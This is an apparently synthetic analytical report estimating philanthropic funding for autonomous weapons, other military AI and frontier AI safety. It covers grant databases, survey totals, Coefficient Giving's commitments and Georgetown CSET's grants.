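# How Philanthropic Money Divides Among Autonomous Weapons, Military AI and Frontier AI Safety

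## The three areas and how gifts to them are recorded

Philanthropic donors pay for a good deal of the work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some support campaigns and research on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own. Some support work on other military uses of AI, such as software that advises commanders or gives early warning of an attack. Others fund research and policy work on the safety of the most capable general AI systems. A few fund more than one of these areas.

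No public register shows how philanthropic money divides among the three problems. An estimate has to combine grant databases, tax returns, charities' accounts and surveys, which follow different rules about what to count and when. Donors care about the division partly because many of them see a problem's neglectedness (how few resources it already receives) as a sign that extra money would do more good there.

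### What belongs in each area

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to the wording of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a person switches the weapon on, and it applies force when its sensors detect heat, shape, speed or a radar signal that fits a general "target profile", such as that of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC's examples of such weapons already in use include mines, the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. The technology can be crude, and it "may, but need not" involve AI.

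States agreed on their own wording on 4 September 2026, in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. Aurel Sari examines it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The text covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", with no intervention by a human operator. The reference to death makes it narrower than the ICRC's definition. But it is looser than earlier drafts, which required "functionally integrated" components, because it requires only that the components operate together. Sari points out that, under a literal reading, a sensor or an analysis program could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can feed information to one.

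Most differences between these definitions affect only borderline grants, since the same campaigns and institutes work on the whole subject whichever definition they prefer. Mines are the exception, because if a landmine is an autonomous weapon, a literal count would include every gift for mine clearance, an older field of charity with its own treaties and donors. Those gifts have to be excluded, or they would obscure how much money goes to the newer problem. The work of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, clearly belongs in the count. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists events that the campaign organised for diplomats at both 2026 sessions of the expert group, including one to launch a publication with recommendations for states.

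Military AI is a wider category. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the subject lists autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Other military AI means everything on that list except autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems, for example, sort large amounts of data to help officers decide, and one danger is that officers rely on the output too much. The ICRC's 2025 paper excludes these systems from its subject because a human still decides, at least formally, on the attack. A foundation's gift for a study of that over-reliance would count entirely as other military AI.

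Frontier AI safety aims to reduce severe risks from the most capable general AI systems through research, policy and the training of people. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The page for its AI fund, *Navigating Transformative AI*, lists misuse, accidents and loss of control among the risks. The fund pays for technical safety research, governance and policy work, and "capacity building", which means bringing more people into the field. It also supports new projects that would matter most if very powerful AI arrives soon. One of its smaller grants, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Lee Foster — LLM Misuse Database*, provided $223,000 for a database of attempts to misuse large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

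### Where the areas meet

Autonomous weapons are part of military AI, except for crude ones that contain no AI. A total for military AI therefore already includes most of the money for autonomous weapons, and adding the two totals counts that money twice. Suppose donors give $90 million to frontier AI safety and $10 million to military AI, of which $4 million goes to autonomous weapons. They have given $100 million, but adding the totals for the three areas gives $104 million. Recording the $10 million as $4 million for autonomous weapons and $6 million for other military AI avoids the double counting.

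Real grants don't always fit into one area. For example, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has a programme, described in *Artificial intelligence and autonomy*, that supports both the negotiations on autonomous weapons and the broader discussions of AI in the military domain. A gift to the whole programme supports both, and a one-line grant record gives no way to divide the money between them.

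The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, works on both autonomous weapons and frontier AI safety. After a CCW conference failed to open treaty negotiations in November 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quoted the institute's Max Tegmark and the director of Stop Killer Robots, both complaining about the result. The two areas also overlap intellectually. The EA Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety donors, has a topic page, *Autonomous weapon*, that files the subject under existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The page lists an essay by Anthony Aguirre on why people who worry about such risks should care about these weapons. A donor who agrees with Aguirre may well record a gift to oppose autonomous weapons as AI safety.

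Work on military AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe overlaps with both other military AI work and frontier AI safety. The same page lists a long piece on that theme by Matthijs Maas and colleagues. For security think tanks such as Georgetown University's CSET, whole budgets are hard to classify. Grants of any of these kinds are dual-purpose, and the cautious approach is to report two totals for each area, a low one that excludes the doubtful grants and a high one that includes them.

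### The kinds of record

A funder's own grant database is the quickest source and usually the most detailed. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, its databases hold the "vast majority" of its grants, and entries typically appear within a few months. The organisation withholds grants when publicity could endanger the recipient or undermine the work, especially in sensitive political settings. This exception could plausibly cover work on weapons policy. Some entries combine several grants, and some are contracts. Until mid-2025, the organisation also wrote a short summary page for most grants. Later grants don't have one, which makes them harder to assign to an area.

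Databases also differ in whether they record promises or payments, so adding their figures without checking would mix the two. The Gates Foundation's *Committed grants* records promises and omits direct charitable contracts. EA Funds, a group of small charitable funds, lists the amount of each payout.

US tax returns are slower, but funders must file them. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one family or company, files Form 990-PF. NCFP's *What is the 990-PF and who needs to fill one out?* explains that the form itemises the foundation's grants and that the foundation must let the public see it. The form lists grants paid in the year separately from those approved for later payment, so it is one of the few records with both figures. Tax990's *Understanding Form 990-PF*, a guide from a tax-filing company, gives the due date for calendar year 2025 as 15 May 2026, or 16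 November with the usual extension. A gift from January 2025 could therefore go unreported for more than 22 months.

Public charities, which raise money from many donors, file Form 990 instead. It shows the charity's income, spending and larger grants to other US organisations. *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), from the US tax authority, the IRS, still requires charities to report their contributors' names to the agency. The IRS generally lets charities keep those names out of public view, but does not let private foundations do the same. So a researcher can follow money out of a foundation much more easily than into a campaign.

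Records of a funder's outgoing grants can be split among several payers. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains that the company employing most of its staff generally does not pay grants. It recommends them for payment by a sister organisation or by outside partners such as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Checking Coefficient Giving's database against tax returns therefore requires searching the returns of several payers, some of which also handle gifts for thousands of unrelated donors. Most foundations outside the United States file no such return.

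Audited accounts, which an independent accountant has checked, are the best evidence of an organisation's total income and spending. They usually come out within a year of the end of the financial year they cover. They seldom divide spending by topic finely enough to separate, say, autonomous weapons from other disarmament work. Their income figures can also mislead, because under US accounting rules a charity records an unconditional promise of several years' funding as income in the year of the promise. One large grant can therefore make income appear to rise sharply and then fall. Recipients' annual reports fill some of these gaps by describing projects and often naming donors. But they are partly fundraising documents, with no fixed form, and many omit the size of each gift.

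Field surveys gather figures for many funders at once. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of AI safety funders, gives money moved in 2025 and estimates for 2026 well before the tax returns are available, but its figures are often, in its own words, "best guesses". It lists $10 million for one fund, AISTOF, in 2025, but the accompanying note refers to $30 million raised over three years, and the amount given out is unreported. For Coefficient Giving, it counts only public grants because the compiler did not know the size of the nonpublic ones. The bulletin covers only AI safety, so figures for the two military areas have to come from other sources.

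### Promises, payments and money passed on

A commitment is money a funder has promised, often for several years, counted in the year of the promise. A payment is money transferred in a given year. The difference is small for a grant paid all at once, though one approved in December may not be paid until February. At Coefficient Giving, the median wait from formal approval to payment in 2024 was 22 days for US nonprofits and 76 days for universities abroad, and over 99.5 percent of the grants it conditionally approved went on to receive the money. The gap is larger for grants paid over several years. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* also uses "committed" for money that a recipient has already spent or is under contract to spend.

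Regranting means passing on money received from another funder. The Long-Term Future Fund did this for years. EA Funds, which has announced that the fund is closing, says the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists it among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, which also exists to make grants. A foundation's dollar could go to the Long-Term Future Fund, then to Lightcone Commons and then to a researcher, and adding up all three gifts would count it three times. Avoiding this means subtracting every gift made with money already counted. This is hard to do exactly, because a regranting fund pools money from many donors and may keep it until the next year.

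A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project that has no legal or financial standing of its own. The project's money is recorded under the sponsor's name and in the sponsor's accounts, so a search for the project may find nothing. A researcher can also count the same money twice by entering the funder's grant to the sponsor and the project's income from the sponsor as separate gifts.

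This report covers only philanthropic money, so it excludes government and company spending, such as defence ministries' research and the safety teams inside AI companies. It also excludes company contributions to pooled funds. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients from an AI industry body's fund, and any company money in that fund does not count. The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify because its wealth is a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, but its gifts count as philanthropy because a nonprofit makes them.

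A hypothetical grant shows how much these rules can change a total. In 2025 a foundation promises a charity $3 million, and it pays $1 million a year from 2025 through 2027. In 2026 the charity promises and pays $1 million of the grant to a smaller group.

| Counting rule | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments, foundation's gift only | $3M | $0 | $0 | $3M |
| Commitments, both gifts added | $3M | $1M | $0 | $4M |
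| Payments, foundation's gift only | $1M | $1M | $1M | $3M |
| Payments, both gifts added | $1M | $2M | $1M | $4M |

The total for 2026 can be anything from nothing to $2 million, even though nobody has misreported anything. Averaging over three years removes the gap between promises and payments here, but not the extra $1 million from double counting. If the charity works on frontier AI safety and the smaller group campaigns against autonomous weapons, the division between areas also depends on the method. All $3 million counts toward frontier AI safety if gifts are classified by first recipient, but $1 million of it counts toward autonomous weapons if they are classified by final use.

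### Shares and ratios

Let W, M and F stand for the totals for autonomous weapons, other military AI and frontier AI safety, all for the same years, in the same currency and under the same counting rule. Then:

- Share of autonomous weapons = W ÷ (W + M + F), and likewise for the other two areas.
- Ratio of frontier AI safety to autonomous weapons = F ÷ W.

In an invented example, autonomous weapons receive $2 million, military AI $8 million and frontier AI safety $90 million. Autonomous weapons have 2 percent of the total, and frontier AI safety receives 45 times as much. Another $2 million of disarmament grants might also concern autonomous weapons. Including them halves the ratio to 22.5 but lowers the share of frontier AI safety only from 90 percent to about 88. The ratio is this sensitive because its denominator is small, so it needs a range. The low end is the low total for frontier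 AI safety divided by the high total for autonomous weapons, and the high end is the high total for frontier AI safety divided by the low total for autonomous weapons.

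## Frontier AI safety: Coefficient Giving and the field surveys

Three surveys give funding totals for frontier AI safety, from $1.75 million for 2014 to more than $500 million for 2025. Their compilers counted different things, so part of the apparent growth comes from changes of method. The recent totals are uncertain mainly because of one funder, Coefficient Giving, whose own figure for 2024 is more than two and a half times what a researcher found in public grant data.

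### The early surveys

The oldest figures are in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The centre is a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how their money and time can do the most good. The survey adds up the budgets of organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. In 2014 almost all of that work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which together spent $1.75 million. The total reached $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had programmes on the subject. The survey's forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, which its author called "a very loose guess".

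This survey tries to count money in the year recipients do the work, rather than the year a donor announces the grant. For example, the Future of Life Institute awarded a round of research grants in 2015. The survey assumes that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. A count of commitments would put the whole sum in 2015.

The totals also include company spending. The author assumed that each safety researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, and used conversations to estimate how much of their time they spent on safety. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had joined recently. The survey excludes near-term AI policy and computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as verifying software, for reasons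 other than AI safety. The 2016 total is a rough estimate of a small community's spending, most but not all of which was philanthropic.

Stephen McAleese's survey, which he updated in January 2025, uses the main funders' grant databases to estimate funding of $111.2 million for 2024. He counts research on reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. For 2019, between the two surveys' figures, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million. The increase from $6.56 million in 2016 to $111.2 million in 2024 represents average growth of about 42 percent a year.

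| Funder or programme | McAleese's estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | $63.6M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2M |
| US National Science Foundation programme | $10.0M |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9M |
| Future of Life Institute | $5.0M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.0M |
| AI Safety Fund | $3.0M |
| Manifund | $1.5M |
| Other | $1.0M |
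| Total | $111.2M |

Some of this money is not philanthropic. The National Science Foundation is a government agency, although Open Philanthropy paid $5 million towards the programme's $20 million over two years. The Superalignment grants came through OpenAI, the company. The AI Safety Fund combines money from AI companies with gifts from donors who, according to the Frontier Model Forum, include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Removing all three leaves $88.3 million. McAleese estimated that safety teams inside AI companies cost a further $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million), but left them out of this table.

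The table also leaves out some philanthropic money, with no row for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and was already moving money to AI safety in 2024. McAleese found $19.86 million in grants of all kinds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Tallinn does much of his giving, and assigned two-thirds of it to AI safety. SFF's chart now shows $41 million for 2024.

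### Adding up the 2026 bulletin

The newest survey is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which the funding platform Manifund keeps up to date. The version of 1 November 2026 has figures for 13 funders. It covers "the AI safety space", which it doesn't define more strictly, and its figures mix grants already made with plans, private communications and guesses. The bulletin gives no totals, so those in the last row below are sums of its rows.

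| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AISTOF | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M |
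| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M |
| Sum | $566.2M | $1,852M |

A version from August 2026 adds up to $554 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026. These totals are close to the earlier version's, but some rows changed a great deal. The forecast for Longview fell from $350 million to $200 million because the compiler replaced an extrapolation from a running total on Longview's website with a target from its hiring materials. Longview has since taken those materials down, and no current page of its website gives a target for 2026. The forecasts for SFF and Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform, more than doubled. The estimate for AISTOF in 2025 rose from $10 million to $15 million.

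Several rows overlap. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. AISTOF gave $1.75 million in 2025 and $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026 through its account at Manifund, which has its own row. The Long-Term Future Fund is spending its last $3.7 million mostly through Lightcone Commons, with about $0.9 million going to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Even if all of BlueDot's grants came from money already counted elsewhere, these overlaps would total about $17 million in 2026, less than 1 percent of the sum. This is consistent with the bulletin's caveat that repeated money should not change the overall picture much. Gifts from Coefficient Giving's other clients could be a larger overlap, since some of those donors may also give through Longview or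 another listed fund, but no public record shows how much.

The rows also differ in how much they include. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its causes, including animal welfare. SFF's $35 million also covers all its causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns about $29 million of that year's $34.33 million to AI. Astralis has no figure for 2025, but some of the more than $30 million it raised and spent in its first 18 months may belong to that year.

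The bulletin's table covers thirteen funders, but its notes mention several more, including the Future of Life Institute and Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations. Smaller gifts from general foundations don't appear at all. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, for instance, records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings of leading scientists on AI risk. It would take hundreds of gifts of that size to change the total noticeably.

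Manifund also runs Trace, a database that listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding from more than 800 funders by November 2026. It has the widest coverage of any source, but Manifund says that AI assigns most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders that do not report are "best guesses". For example, Trace puts AISTOF's giving since its founding at $47 million but itemises only 9 percent of it. Trace is more useful for finding grants than for checking the bulletin's sum, because the database and the sum rely on many of the same records and estimates.

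### Why the counts of Coefficient Giving disagree

McAleese found $63.6 million from Coefficient Giving for 2024. The funder published its own figures in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its figures cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding"; work on biological risks has a separate total.

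The two counts for 2024 differ by $104 million, probably in large part because of late publication. McAleese updated his count in January 2025, and the funder's grants usually take a few months to appear in its database. If the funder had given evenly through the year and each grant had taken three months to appear, a quarter of the money, or $42 million, would have been missing in January.

Later years fit this explanation. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that by mid-October 2026, the public list for Coefficient Giving's AI fund contained 189 grants from 2025, worth $324.3 million. That is 92 percent of the funder's own figure for the year, although the two may not cover exactly the same work. For 2026 the list had only 75 grants, worth $240.6 million, which is less than the funder had committed in August alone. Anyone using the list at that point to measure 2026 giving would have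 been badly wrong, probably in the same way as McAleese was.

The 2026 grants missing from the database at the start of November include some very large ones. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute. Together these three grants total more than $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants on the list. Coefficient Giving announced all three itself, so secrecy cannot explain their absence.

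Some grants stay private, and the 2025 figures give a rough idea of how much money they might involve. If the AI fund's list and the $351 million cover the same work, $27 million was still missing from the list more than nine months after the year ended, though some of it may yet appear. If private grants made up a similar share in 2024, they would explain about $13 million of that year's gap.

Fieldbuilding (also called capacity building) could explain much of the remainder. McAleese's definition covers only research, and he listed effective altruism community growth separately from AI safety when describing Open Philanthropy's giving. His count would have excluded training grants filed under community growth, while the funder's own count includes fieldbuilding. No published figures divide the $168 million into research and fieldbuilding, so the size of this effect is unknown. Subtracting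 $42 million for late publication and $13 million for private grants leaves about $49 million of the gap, which two grants the size of BlueDot's would cover.

Multi-year grants are a weaker explanation for the gap. They would create one if the funder counted the full commitment at once and McAleese counted only one year of it. But a database entry normally records the full amount of a grant under a single date, so both counts should treat such grants alike. Multi-year grants matter more for estimating how much work the money supports in a given year. Coefficient Giving's renewal for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is worth $68 million over three years, and the Redwood money covers two years. Together these 2026 commitments total $138 million but provide only about $58 million a year.

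For 2024, $168 million is the better figure for what Coefficient Giving promised, and $63.6 million is best read as a low count of the research grants already public at the time. Using the larger figure, and leaving out government and company money, raises the year's total from McAleese's $111.2 million to about $193 million. Filling the gaps in his table could raise it to about $237 million, if Longview gave just under $30 million and two-thirds of SFF's $41 million went to AI safety. The 2025 total, using Coefficient Giving's own $351 million, is about $508 million. By these totals, giving in 2025 was between 2.1 and 2.6 times that in 2024, whereas comparing the published surveys directly gives a fivefold increase.

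### AI policy and the $409 million

The bulletin's $409 million for 2025 is higher than the funder's own $351 million because the compiler added the AI fund's list, at $324.3 million, to that of the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund, which had 43 grants worth $85.0 million. The second fund is not limited to AI, so the bulletin's total probably includes some work on other risks. That fund's listed total for 2025 also fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million during two weeks in September 2026, apparently because the funder changed the dates or categories of some grants. The total in the bulletin's August version was $400 million.

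It is harder to tell whether the $351 million includes AI policy. Coefficient Giving's description of that total does not mention policy, though a Coefficient Giving job page confirms that its AI fund includes it. The evidence in the September 2026 article is mixed. The article mentions a new head of AI policy work in Washington, and one of its examples of expanding grantees is Epoch AI, whose renewal was recommended in part by Luke Muehlhauser, the head of the governance team. But Epoch's work on data and benchmarks could equally count as technical research or fieldbuilding.

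If the $351 million includes policy grants, the AI fund's public list falls $27 million short. If it excludes them, subtracting the policy grants on the list from its $324.3 million total increases the shortfall by the same amount. With $50 million of policy grants on the list, for example, $77 million of other work would be missing from it. Some of the missing money could be fieldbuilding grants on the GCR Opportunities list, and the rest would be unpublished.

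This report counts policy as part of frontier AI safety. If the funder left policy out, $351 million is too low for 2025 and the bulletin's $409 million may be closer, though partly by accident. The two figures are a reasonable range, although unpublished policy grants could push the true amount above it. Separately, Coefficient Giving's older grants to security think tanks are hard to classify. Future figures may be clearer because Coefficient Giving has moved its US AI policy grants to a new team under Caleb Watney, while Muehlhauser's team keeps international policy.

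The $1 billion expected for 2026 is similarly ambiguous. On the job page, it covers both AI and biosecurity. In the September article, it covers AI alone, and biosecurity grants add more than $150 million. Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), from May, uses the figure for AI money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz; gifts from other donors that Coefficient Giving advises would be additional. If the job page is right, AI's share could be around $850 million. A figure slightly above $1 billion is more likely, because the September article is the most recent of the three sources and the most explicit about what it includes.

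Muehlhauser also warned that a staff shortage could hold the money back. He wrote that having one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars stay in an account for another year. By September the funder had simplified its approvals, so a typical grant needed active agreement from only one person besides its main investigator. The $352 million in August suggests that the change worked, at least for large grants.

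Some of the money may also be counted under a different cause. Coefficient Giving has begun investing in companies that work on AI and biosecurity, and by default it and Good Ventures give the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient Giving does this to keep its policy grants free of any financial interest in AI companies. According to the charity, Coefficient Giving expects to have invested several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027. A researcher who sorts gifts by recipient would record the donated shares as global health, even though the original investment pays for AI or biosecurity work.

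### The OpenAI Foundation and other funders in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation is the least certain large entry for 2026. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025, but these grants were for local communities and the opportunities of AI, so its entry for 2025 is zero. In June 2026 Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. According to his *Resilience in the age of AI*, the programme has four parts: protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people.

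Only model safety clearly falls entirely within frontier AI safety. The pandemic and cybersecurity grants count if they address what advanced AI could help attackers do, but grants for air cleaning or protective equipment would also help against natural outbreaks. Research on how children use chatbots does not count. If the foundation divided the $130 million equally, model safety would get about $33 million, but nothing suggests that it does.

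As of 1 November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of recipients. The bulletin cites a September report by the news site Inside Philanthropy, which said the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes and approved agreements worth more than $750 million. Its goal of giving $1 billion within a year counts approved agreements, not cash. The bulletin extrapolated its figure of $250 million for AI safety from these plans, so the figure belongs only in a high count. A strict low count would include nothing from the foundation until the recipients are known.

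The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2026 results are much firmer. Its main round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of its own estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The general track received $13.49 million, within the planned $10 million to $20 million, but the track for projects that promote freedom received $31.22 million, far above the forecast of $2 million to $4 million. SFF has already reduced the round's total once, by about $1.4 million, and warns that details may change again. If AI's share was the same as in 2025, about $53 million of the round went to AI.

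The 2026 round also had a new donor, Moskovitz, who provided $29.03 million alongside Tallinn's $34.10 million. Tallinn was the only funder named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Without Moskovitz's contribution, SFF's total would have been slightly lower than in 2025.

Much of the $1.85 billion for 2026 is still a forecast. Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, but had published no results by 1 November. Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60 million by August, which does not necessarily mean that it had granted the money. The German investor Jan Beckers promised the GTR AI Safety Fund, which is new in 2026, €50 million over three to seven years, or between €7 million and €17 million a year. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy,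 had closed three calls for AI safety proposals without announcing any winners.

### How concentrated the giving is

Coefficient Giving's share depends on the year and on which figures go into the total.

| Year and basis | Coefficient Giving | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, McAleese's figures | $63.6M | $111.2M | 57% |
| 2024, McAleese's figures without government and company programmes | $63.6M | $88.3M | 72% |
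| 2025, the bulletin's figures | $409M | $566.2M | 72% |
| 2025, with the funder's own figure | $351M | $508.2M | 69% |
| 2026, the bulletin's forecasts | $1,000M | $1,852M | 54% |
| 2026, the same without the OpenAI Foundation | $1,000M | $1,602M | 62% |

The two figures for 2025 are close, and the best estimate of Coefficient Giving's share that year is about 70 percent. Its 2024 share was probably at least as high, because McAleese's count missed more than half of its commitments. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $168 million would put the share between 71 and 87 percent, depending on how much Longview and SFF gave. The 2017 survey counts what recipients spent, so it gives no comparable share.

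Giving seems to be less concentrated in 2026, but that finding relies on forecasts of what the smaller funders will give. If Coefficient Giving commits its $1 billion and the others give only half of what the bulletin expects, Coefficient Giving's share will again be 70 percent.

The number of funders also overstates how many people provide the money. Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Moskovitz has also given $29 million through SFF and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If those gifts are separate from the $1 billion, they raise the share from this source in 2026 to about 56 percent. Tallinn pays for most of the rest of SFF's grants and offered Lightcone Commons $10 million if other donors matched it. A charity with grants from Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons may therefore depend largely on two fortunes.

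Recipients notice the imbalance. When asked why good organisations still lacked money, Muehlhauser wrote that some were looking for other funders, and that money from outside Coefficient Giving was scarcer. Coefficient Giving's decisions can therefore shape the whole field within a few months. The $160 million for Resolution is more than McAleese's 2024 total for all funders combined.

The donors' wealth is also exposed to the industry whose risks they want to reduce. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily invested in AI, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. A fall in the value of AI companies could therefore reduce several of the largest amounts in the bulletin at once. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety may be worth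 less if AI has stalled.

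## Georgetown's CSET and other security grants that fit several areas

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a national security think tank at Georgetown University, was one of Coefficient Giving's biggest early investments in AI policy. It received more than $100 million in three grants, all of which Coefficient Giving classified under risks from advanced AI. CSET has written about AI accidents, but also about computer chips, immigration, biotechnology and the Chinese army's purchases. A researcher could therefore count about $100 million as frontier AI safety, count it as other military AI, or exclude it.

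### The grants and the funder's reasons

Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, recommended $55 million over five years in January 2019 to launch CSET, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021. The two later grants were for general support, which a recipient can spend on any of its work, although Open Philanthropy wrote that the last one was particularly for work on security and AI. The three grants total $101.92 million.

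CSET announced the August 2021 grant as a $42 million increase, and Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, used the same figure. Neither explained the extra $3 million. The lower figure is safer because it also appears in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, the matching record from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Good Ventures lists the grant under both "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so anyone who adds up the totals for each label will count it twice.

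CSET expected its funding to last through 2025. Spread evenly over seven years, the three grants provide about $14.6 million a year. Counted by the year they were committed, they total $55 million in 2019, nothing in 2020 and $46.92 million in 2021. Coefficient Giving is not among the 2025 donors that CSET (2026) thanked in its latest annual report. The largest donors thanked were Craig Falls and Google.org. The classification of CSET therefore has a large effect on the totals around 2020 and very little effect on those for 2025.

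The funder based its case for the first grant on the risks of accidents and arms races. It thought national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents and can make rivals more likely to strike first. It argued that better advice would make governments more careful with advanced AI, but worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation. Much of its confidence came from CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, whom it considered unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny left for the White House in February 2021, and six months later the funder approved the $38.92 million under the same label.

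Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, gives a broader explanation. The funder wanted to improve the outcome of "transformative AI" and was willing to pay for any work that might help, whether or not the recipient was interested in the idea. It defined transformative AI as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software need not be very capable. The post's example is a set of narrow AI systems that automate key parts of American and Russian nuclear command and cause an accidental war.

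So the funder was consistent in filing a security think tank under AI risk, but its category is wider than frontier AI safety, which concerns only the most capable general systems. A narrow program inside a nuclear command system belongs under other military AI, however much damage it could do. In the same post, the funder guessed that more than 90 percent of the 2019 CSET grant supported "AI governance", a term that covers all the norms, laws and institutions that affect what AI does to society, including military ones. The figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how much of the money went to frontier AI safety.

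### What CSET produced

CSET has studied military AI from the start. In an early two-part analysis, it examined which autonomous and AI-enabled technologies the Pentagon was developing and how they might affect strategic issues. In 2023 it published a series on Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field large numbers of cheap autonomous drones. For a September 2025 report, its Applications team reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts awarded by the Chinese military to see how civilian companies were helping to modernise it. A follow-up in February 2026 covered what the military had asked suppliers to build.

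A good deal of this work helps armed forces adopt AI. CSET's *Applications* describes the team's central question as how the US government and its allies can use AI and other new technologies effectively. Two of the team's 2026 reports discuss the benefits of decision-support systems and the obstacles to using them more widely. Another recommends ways to get secure software to troops faster. All of these reports are about military AI, but a donor measuring how much money goes to reducing its dangers would leave most of them out, because including them makes the problem look less neglected than it is.

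CSET spent much of its first three years on chips and talent, and published more than ten analyses of the semiconductor supply chain in that period. It found that China still depended on the United States and its allies for manufacturing equipment, and that export controls on this equipment would work only if several countries joined in. Some of the recommendations ended up in the CHIPS for America Act. CSET also found that more than 90 percent of foreign students who finish AI-related doctorates in the United States are still there a year later, and more than 80 percent after five years. It used results like these to argue for changes to immigration law.

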